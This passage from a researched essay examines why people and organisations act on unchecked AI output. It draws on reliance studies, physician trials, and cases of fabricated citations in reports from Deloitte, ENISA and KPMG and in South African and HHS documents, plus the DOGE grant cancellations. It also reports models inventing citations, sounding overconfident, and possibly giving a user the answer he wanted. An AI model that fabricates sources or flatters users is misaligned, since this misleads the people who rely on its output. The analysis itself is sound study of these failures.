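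They call those tasks the runaway risk zone and expect firms to automate them anyway, because the firm keeps the profit while others share the damage. They also expect verification to become harder, because automation removes the junior work that teaches people to spot mistakes, and experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. Without intervention, the economy drifts towards what they call a "Hollow Economy", where measured output grows quickly but its usefulness does not. In the alternative, an "Augmented Economy", liability rules, training simulators and monitoring tools let verification keep up.

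In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray reports that Catalini compared unverified output to a debt that will come due. Catalini's example was the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people had not fully understood. Murray also cites research in the paper that found employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That fits the prediction about junior work, but it doesn't show that experienced checkers are becoming scarce.

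Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated their theory with empirical data. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and leave the full mathematics of several extensions to a later version. The equations can therefore show how a gap might widen, but not how wide it is now or when it would become dangerous.

The widening is also nearly an assumption, because computing power appears in the formula for automation but not in the one for verification, so more computing can only help production. An extension lets AI do the checking, which lowers the measured cost, but Catalini and colleagues then assume that the checker shares the producer's blind spots and that this does great damage. The results in *Selective Verification* suggest how much depends on that assumption. When its checker always failed if the workers shared a failure, checking every answer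 left 11.8% wrong, slightly more than with no checks. When the checker was wrong only 2% of the time throughout, checking a quarter of the answers cut errors by about a third.

A more basic problem is that the production equation assigns no value to unverified work, even when the work is correct. If a model errs in 0.5% of drafts, Lijo's worker would be right to use them unchecked, and most of that output would be valuable. Catalini and colleagues therefore probably overstate how much society loses when checking falls behind.

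It is also uncertain whether firms buy too little verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a rival model in which owners pay for verification to stop AI agents from chasing a score instead of doing useful work. If the firms face no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare because of its effect on wages. If they do face a common risk, more verification may or may not raise welfare overall, but moving a little money from AI capacity into verification would. This last result partly supports Catalini and colleagues' advice but not their diagnosis.

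### Where checking is cheaper than producing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 in seconds. Catalini and colleagues make an exception for tasks like this, citing mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. Proofs fit well, particularly if a program such as Lean can confirm each step. Protein folding fits less well because confirming a predicted structure in a laboratory can take months, far longer than running the program that predicted it.

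Checking generated work can take less time than doing the work by hand but more time than generating it. GDPval is a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. Lijo calculates from the GDPval figures that the time experts need for review limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, however good its drafts are. Review therefore takes about 28% as long as doing the task unaided. This makes the model well worth using, but generating a draft takes far less time than reviewing it, so reviewers can still fall behind.

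Whether a tool saves money after review also depends on the kind of work. Ahuja's tests included copying twelve details, such as fees, from a fund's documents into a form. The models made no errors, and a reviewer could check each entry against the page, so the tool would save money even if someone reviewed everything. When a reviewer has to make the same judgement again, checking costs nearly as much as the original decision and the saving disappears.

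The ministry's two-page summary gives the wrong number of bridges and omits the uninspected third of the network. The official can catch the wrong number in a minute by opening the engineers' chapter. To discover the omission, the official has to read most of the ninety pages, which is most of the work of writing the summary unaided.

A page number beside each figure would make some of these checks quicker. In Lijo's model, faster checking improves the finished work, while a more accurate language model often doesn't. If the average time to find an error falls from five minutes to one, the share of finished work with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.17%.

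## Why people accept wrong answers

The ministry official could easily have caught the wrong number of bridges but signed anyway. The summary may have read well or sounded certain. The official may have been short of time before Friday, known little about bridges, or expected a number close to 140. Experiments can separate some of these explanations, but researchers first have to establish when someone has relied on a machine.

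### How researchers measure reliance

Most studies borrow a design from research on human advice. In the judge-advisor design, a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. In AI studies the machine supplies the advice. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice, but people who would have given the same answer anyway also count as agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that use the first answer to get around this. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the advice. If 40 first answers differ from the advice and people change 10 of them to match it, the switch fraction is 25%. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

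weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the official first guesses that 100 bridges need urgent repair, sees the model's figure of 200, and settles on 160. The weight is (160 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.6, because the official moved 60% of the way to the model's figure. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it scores 1.

Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers. If the true number is 410, the official would have done better to go all the way to 200, even though 200 is wrong. To study appropriate reliance, researchers have to calculate the measures separately for right and wrong advice. A person who switches 90% of the time in both cases relies heavily on the machine and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

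Another approach is to count how often people make the machine's mistake without seeing its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played the patient. An AI assistant ran during every consultation but showed the doctors its possible diagnoses in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to account for only about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect.

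These measures work poorly for long text. The official had no first answer to a ninety-page report, so to calculate a switch fraction, a researcher would have to ask beforehand for the official's opinion on each claim in the summary, which would make the official more alert. A partly correct summary also has no single answer to accept or reject. Weight of advice can't be calculated for the missing warning about uninspected bridges, because there is no advice to move towards. In a longer exchange, the user's requests also shape the answers, and it becomes unclear which ideas came from the user.

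Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording how much of a model's text people keep and whether they open its sources. Both are easy to measure but hard to interpret, because keeping a correct paragraph unchanged is good practice. Most experiments therefore still use short questions with known answers. Their results apply fairly well to a single figure in the official's summary but less well to the whole summary.

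### Two trials with physicians

Medical diagnosis comes closer to the official's situation, because the advice arrives as written reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI use, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference works. The researchers gave 22 of the physicians error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other 22. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

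Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors lowered scores only in those cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

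The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show how much it helped. The trial compared physicians whose ChatGPT advice was always right with physicians whose advice was wrong half the time. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the results don't show whether the second group would have done better with no advice.

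The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. This time every physician faced the errors, but one group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light for each case. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

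Physicians with the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 points higher than those without (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They may have become more careful, but the lights also effectively gave them a second opinion, since two of the three models behind the lights were not ChatGPT. The trial does not separate these two explanations, or the effect of the reminder from that of the lights.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over flawed and sound cases, so it does not show whether the lights made physicians reject correct advice. The trial had three cases of each kind, so any such loss must have been smaller than the gain on the flawed ones. In a hospital, where fewer recommendations are wrong, the total loss could exceed the total gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lights raise performance by 20 points on flawed cases and lower it by 5 points on sound ones. With equal numbers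 of each, the average gain is 7.5 points, close to the trial's result. If only one recommendation in ten is flawed, the average change is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points. The gains and losses would cancel out if one in five were flawed.

### Cognitive surrender

People outside medicine behave similarly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

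Most participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short justification. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that making the chat optional matters, because people who are shown a ready-made AI answer don't get to decide whether to consult the model.

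In the first experiment, people opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. People without access to the chat solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the model was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the model's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people who opened the chat followed its answer in each experiment.

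| Experiment and condition | Followed a right answer (%) | Followed a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 92.7 | 79.8 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2 | 57.7 |

The right-hand column overstates the problem. The model's wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway. Shaw and Nave also count every wrong answer that somebody followed as surrender, even when the person worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

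By the same figures, people did better with a model that was wrong on half the puzzles than with no model. With access, they solved (71.0 + 31.5) ÷ 2, or about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If they had kept using the model in the same way, it would have had to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the puzzles before they were better off alone.

### Separating the causes

In the second experiment, time pressure did not make people follow wrong answers more often. They followed 72.3% with a 30-second limit and 74.6% without one. The limit did make the puzzles much harder, cutting unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, and people who rejected the model's wrong answer were less likely to find the right one in time. A tight deadline may therefore do harm mainly by making it harder for people to find the right answer themselves. The official's case is more extreme, since someone with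 an hour to spare cannot read ninety pages, however suspicious they are.

Lack of expertise is a better-supported explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Because experience made little difference when the suggestions were right, an employer who looked only at everyday results could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered.

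People also defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. If so, the official is more likely to let through a false footnote than a wrong number of bridges, because the footnote is harder to check.

People accept wrong answers even without fluent prose, though fluency may well make the problem worse. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested category rather than a persuasive paragraph. In a study of electrocardiograms that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Many writers blame fluency. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) opens with a manager who has a model translate emails into Thai, which the manager can't read, and sends them unchecked because they look finished.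 But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. Researchers could measure its effect by giving people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose.

A confident tone is different from fluency, since a fluent sentence can still express doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. They were about a quarter of a point more confident when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether its advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. Models tend to sound certain partly because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones whether or not they are right.

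People may accept a wrong answer because it agrees with what they already believe, but this cause is the hardest to isolate. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* argues that people ask leading questions, get answers that fit those questions and stop looking. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no new experiment. Shaw and Nave's results don't separate this effect from deference to the model, because the model's wrong answer matched people's intuition every time. Testing an assistant that sometimes gave an implausible wrong answer would show how many people follow it against their own judgement.

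### What reduces over-reliance

Some remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that these functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

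Later tests of forcing functions have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did worst with people who take little pleasure in effortful thinking, who probably need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions increased automation bias.

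Committing to an answer first also takes a lot of work when the output is long. The official would have to write a summary of the report before reading the model's, and would then have little need for the model. Committing on only a few important points takes less work. For example, the official could estimate the number of urgent repairs from the engineers' chapter before opening the model's summary.

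Showing the model's uncertainty takes less effort, but the results are mostly disappointing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which confidence scores made people accept more of the high-confidence recommendations and fewer of the low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because people also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure of. Hedged wording lowered people's confidence and made them accept less advice, but did not make them more accurate.

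How an answer displays uncertainty also matters. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more overall. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking.

A warning improves a decision only if it appears mostly on wrong answers and the person, once warned, can do better than the model. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions it marks as doubtful, and its user would be right on 50% of them. Even if the doubt is justified, a user who overrides the model on those questions will be right less often. The traffic lights in Qazi's second trial probably met both conditions. The models behind them could presumably detect many of the planted errors, and the physicians knew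 enough medicine to correct them. Errors that all three models share would still get a green light.

The largest improvement in these experiments came from reward and feedback together. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of the model's right answers, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which hedging did not achieve.

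The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Immediate feedback also requires someone who already knows the right answer, and the official may not learn for years that 410 bridges needed repair. A ministry could still give staff immediate feedback on practice reports with known errors, although people may check a practice report more carefully than a real one.

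### When overriding the machine is the mistake

The experiments so far contained many more planted errors than a good model would make, and in some the model could not outperform its users. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the model could. Its system, MAI-DxO, has language models play a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and discuss a diagnosis. According to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, from IBTimes UK, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

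A physician in that position who overrides the system on 20 out of 100 hard cases, selecting those cases no better than at random, would lose about 17 correct diagnoses and gain about 7, reducing the total from 83 to about 74. Overriding helps only when the physician is more likely to be right than the system, and someone who is right 36% of the time needs good evidence to believe that. Advice to always check the system against one's own judgement is therefore poor for these cases, unless the check brings in something new, such as a test result or a specialist's opinion.

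This comparison is fairer than Microsoft's 2025 version because the physicians had access to reference materials. eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor* reports that the 21 physicians in the 2025 version worked without references or colleagues and got 19.9% right. But the new physicians still worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the consultations were written simulations. When a patient's record lacked the answer to a question, the software could make one up. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, so some of the remaining "correct" answers may be wrong.

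These limits make it uncertain how far the result carries over to a ward, where physicians can see and examine the patient, but they are unlikely to account for the 47-point gap on the written cases. The advantage also doesn't depend on an elaborate system. UA.News reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right.

Physicians often gain little from a language model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped 50 physicians with up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% for physicians who could consult the model on every case and 74% for those without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without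 it.

Other studies found larger benefits. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 92 physicians in which those with GPT-4 performed significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, the AI assistant raised the share of cases where the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%, and consultations took 10.7% longer. The doctors without the assistant had no reference works, so the comparison favors the assistant, and at least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes it. Still, the study found a clear overall gain, even though it also hinted at over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

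Planted errors show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they encounter one. If the loss in Qazi's first trial was about 28 points per flawed case, then advice that is wrong in one case out of twenty would lower scores by about 1.4 points on average compared with perfect advice. A modest gain on the other nineteen would outweigh that. However, a rare error can still matter most, as with a missed cancer, and an average score hides it.

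### What is known about skill loss

A physician who always accepts the diagnosis of a better system, one that is right 83% of the time, may gradually lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. The main evidence is the colonoscopy study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which clinicians' tumour detection rate fell after several months of AI assistance. Shaw and Nave also raise the concern that repeatedly deferring to an AI system can erode unaided performance, citing work on endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

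This evidence is about spotting growths in live images, which depends on sustained visual attention. Finding an unsupported claim in a report takes different abilities, such as knowing the subject and remembering what the source said. Comparing the same clinicians before and after also can't rule out the effects of other changes over those months, such as different patients or a heavier workload.

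There is much less evidence on skill loss from using generated text. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports warnings that trainees may stop forming their own list of possible diagnoses, but these come partly from opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve diagnoses immediately, but this doesn't show how the trainees would do without it a year later. The closest result on writing comes from randomised experiments cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who had written with a model produced less varied ideas, even after the researchers took the model away. That result concerns variety, not the ability to catch mistakes. To measure skill loss in someone like the ministry official, researchers would have to test how well people check reports unaided, let half of them work with a model for several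 months, and then test everyone again.

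## How organisations come to act on unchecked text

The ministry official would usually be one of several people who handle the bridge report. A colleague drafts it, an editor tidies it, a manager reviews it, the official signs it, and the budget office acts on it. Any of them could notice a false figure or footnote, but it can still get through because each has a sensible reason to think someone else has checked it.

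### Why each person leaves the checking to someone else

The colleague who used the model expects a reviewer to check the draft. The editor works on wording and layout and leaves the facts to the engineers. The manager sees sixty neat footnotes and assumes that whoever added them consulted the sources, which was a fairly safe assumption when people typed footnotes by hand. The official relies on the manager's initials, and the budget office, which has no engineers of its own, relies on the responsible ministry's signed report. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead.

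Skipping a check can even seem to save money. In the earlier footnote example, a $20 check saves $90 on average if 10% of footnotes are false. But if the manager believes that colleagues have already removed nine out of ten false footnotes, they will expect only about 1% to be false, and a $20 check would then save only $9 on average. If the editor and the official believe the same, nobody checks, and 10% of the footnotes are still false when the report reaches the budget office.

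Extra reviewers help a lot if they work independently. If three people each have a 50% chance of catching a false footnote, it gets past all of them 12.5% of the time. If each relaxes because of the other two and has only a 10% chance of catching it, it gets through about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for one careful reviewer. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone, which suggests that this risk is real. If all three reviewers read only for the argument and nobody opens a source, adding a fourth who does the same won't help with the footnotes.

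### Errors that arrive with the last edit

In several well-documented cases, the organisation says it used a model for a small job near the end of the work. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind penalties for people on welfare benefits. Deloitte explains how false references got into the July 2025 report in a letter included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. After finishing its review but before issuing the documents, the team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte had trained the staff to compare such output with the sources, and they did review it, but caught only some of the errors.

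On 22 August 2025 a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of problems that a welfare academic had noticed in a report. The list is included in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. The report cited two nonexistent books, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on six pages. It also cited an article credited to Carolyn Adams that appeared not to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

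Deloitte's instruction to "complete" the citations may have mattered more than the formatting. A model may guess a missing title or page number, but it has little to invent when it only has to italicise a finished citation.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gave a similar explanation for errors in two reports from October and November 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that many source links did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. One supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", although Microsoft calls that Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted human error and said it had let AI make "minor editorial revisions".

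These are the organisations' own accounts, and a formatting error is less embarrassing than an error in analysis. If the accounts are accurate, though, the errors entered after most of the reviewing was over. Checking the links would take little time. At ten seconds each, one person could open all 492 in under an hour and a half, and a simple program could find the dead ones much faster.

### Approval without checking

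ENISA had outside readers. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank national liaison officers, a network of incident-response teams and the members of a partnership programme for their "feedback and validation". Those readers presumably checked the account of cyberattacks against what they knew, and had no particular reason to open the links. But anyone who sees that list could easily conclude that the whole document had been checked.

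South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy twice, on 25 March and 1 April 2026 (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). The government published it on 10 April with 67 sources, at least 6 of which did not exist. After journalists questioned the references, the department responsible confirmed that some were fictitious, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft proposed several new AI watchdogs and an insurance fund for people harmed by the technology. Cabinet ministers had those proposals to debate and were unlikely to check references, so their approvals gave the draft more authority without making its sources more reliable.

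According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", which is an informed guess about how the references got into the policy. African Insider reports that the department first said the discrepancies did not affect the policy's substance, but Malatsi later described them as more than a technical problem.

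A client that pays for expert advice has even more reason to assume that someone has checked it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid for quality assurance, but it learned of the false references from the journalist. Deloitte then told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause. The client disputed this in a letter of 8 September, writing that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI.

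News reports differ on how much Deloitte paid back. The final instalment requested in the September letter was A$97,587.11 including tax. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), finance officials told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded $97,587 of a $440,000 contract, or about 22%.

Deloitte also gave two different accounts of its checking. Its letter of 2 September described a review that missed some errors. In an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Between the two, its chief risk officer directed a full re-examination, which produced a corrected report on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced this version too, on 3 February 2026, to make further corrections, according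 to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The re-examination evidently left something to correct, though the page doesn't list the corrections and they may have been trivial.

### What false references reveal about the conclusions

An invented footnote is strong evidence that nobody opened the source, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion is wrong. Deloitte maintained that its Australian findings were unaffected. That could well be true of its work on the software, since an engineer can prove a fault in a program without citing a law article.

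One way to judge the damage from a false reference is to delete it and see what support is left. The Australian report used Carney's article to justify a modular design for the system, but according to the journalist's enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title does not make the article support the design. The design advice may still be sound, but it needs some other justification.

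Deloitte's report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador is more worrying. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page health workforce plan that cost the province nearly $1.6 million. The local news outlet *The Independent* found that the plan based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on papers that do not exist. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author with six others, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and stood by its recommendations. That defence holds only if other evidence supports the conclusions about cost-effectiveness.

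In a report by KPMG, another large consultancy, the errors were in the main text. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* describes false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. All four disputed the claims. The case studies were meant to persuade clients to adopt AI, so without them the report loses much of its argument. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to October 2025, but the errors became public only in June 2026, when GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, published an investigation. EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* reports GPTZero's finding that 5 of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, while 28 attached reworded titles or invented details to a real source.

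GPTZero profits from concern about such errors, but the *Financial Times* verified its findings. The company's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat false claims because a respected firm published them. That seems likely, but his warning doesn't show how often it happens.

In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services began requiring recipients of teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven studies in support. In a lawsuit over the requirement, a lawyer for the plaintiffs told the court that five of the studies could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three resembled articles in other journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles did not support the department's claims either.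 One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners.

Crosscheck also states that a judge found that the policy rested on citations that do not exist. Judge Christopher Cooper was more cautious. He wrote on 19 August that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The court did not establish that anyone at HHS had used AI. The plaintiffs supplied the count at an early stage of the case, although the government did not rebut it. In *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) blocked the policy until a final ruling but declined to reinstate the grants HHS had already cancelled.

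The false citations were only one of Cooper's reasons. The judge also found that the policy was probably too vague and that HHS had not acknowledged how much it was changing. Missing studies mattered more here than in Deloitte's software review because the law reserves part of the money for copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The court had seen no evidence of any such programme built around body literacy.

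| Document | Released | Known errors | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | Nonexistent papers credited to real researchers | Journalists |
| Deloitte's welfare review for Australia | July 2025 | Two nonexistent books, other false citations, a faulty case summary | A welfare academic |
| ENISA's threat reports | October and November 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | University researchers |
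| KPMG's report on AI | October 2025 | Four false case studies, 5 of 45 citations accurate | A detection company |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources fictitious | Journalists |
| HHS's funding notices | June 2026 | 5 of 7 citations not found as cited | The plaintiffs' lawyers |

Outsiders found the errors in all six cases. That doesn't prove internal review usually fails, because errors that colleagues catch before publication don't make the news. The table also favours errors that are easy to find, such as a nonexistent book, over omissions like the uninspected bridges. The cases show that organisations with trained staff, written policies and plenty of reviewers can act on unchecked text, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

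### When a model recommends or decides

In all these cases, people still chose the policy or wrote the recommendations, and any model helped only with the text. A model can also recommend an action, for example by flagging which bridges to close. Checking that recommendation means assessing each bridge, which takes more work than comparing a summary with its source. A model's output can also be the decision itself, as when a program rejects an application without anyone reviewing it. The applicant may then be the first person to check the decision, but only if they know they can appeal.

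In practice, a recommendation becomes a decision if the person in charge approves everything without checking it. The cancellation of American humanities grants in April 2025 came close to this, although the people in charge also wanted the result. McMahon (2026) sets out the evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The cancellations covered more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, ran the process, and neither had experience in awarding grants.

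The agency's staff had already rated grants by their connection to topics that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked as unconnected. He asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI, and required a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither DOGE employee read the grant applications.

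ChatGPT said that a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities related to DEI. It said the same of a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, on the grounds that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what answer Fox wanted and given it. Nobody tested that, and the wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, because it asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, and almost any study of people relates to diversity in some way.

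Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings into lists for the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the explanations, but when he checked them he noticed that some showed no connection to DEI. On 1 April he emailed DOGE to ask it to spare those grants. He had no power to spare them himself, and he conceded in the email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, rejected the request, and DOGE sent out the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

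For many of the grants on DOGE's cancellation lists, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a decision that people had already made. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, and McDonald testified that the aim was a clean slate. If officials were going to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT's answers can't have changed many outcomes. Calling this over-reliance on a chatbot would be too simple, because a more accurate model would not remove the danger.

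In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Better classifications would not have given it that authority. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government must rescind its termination letters but does not have to pay out the money immediately.

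The use of ChatGPT became known only because the grantees sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. Those documents and the testimony showed how Fox had built the lists. An applicant who receives a standard letter and doesn't sue is unlikely to learn that a chatbot was involved, so similar cases may well remain unknown.

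A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed about 120 children. Press reports, including *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), blame over-reliance on AI along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, whose targeting system American forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nobody has established that generated text played any part.

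### How much output organisations review

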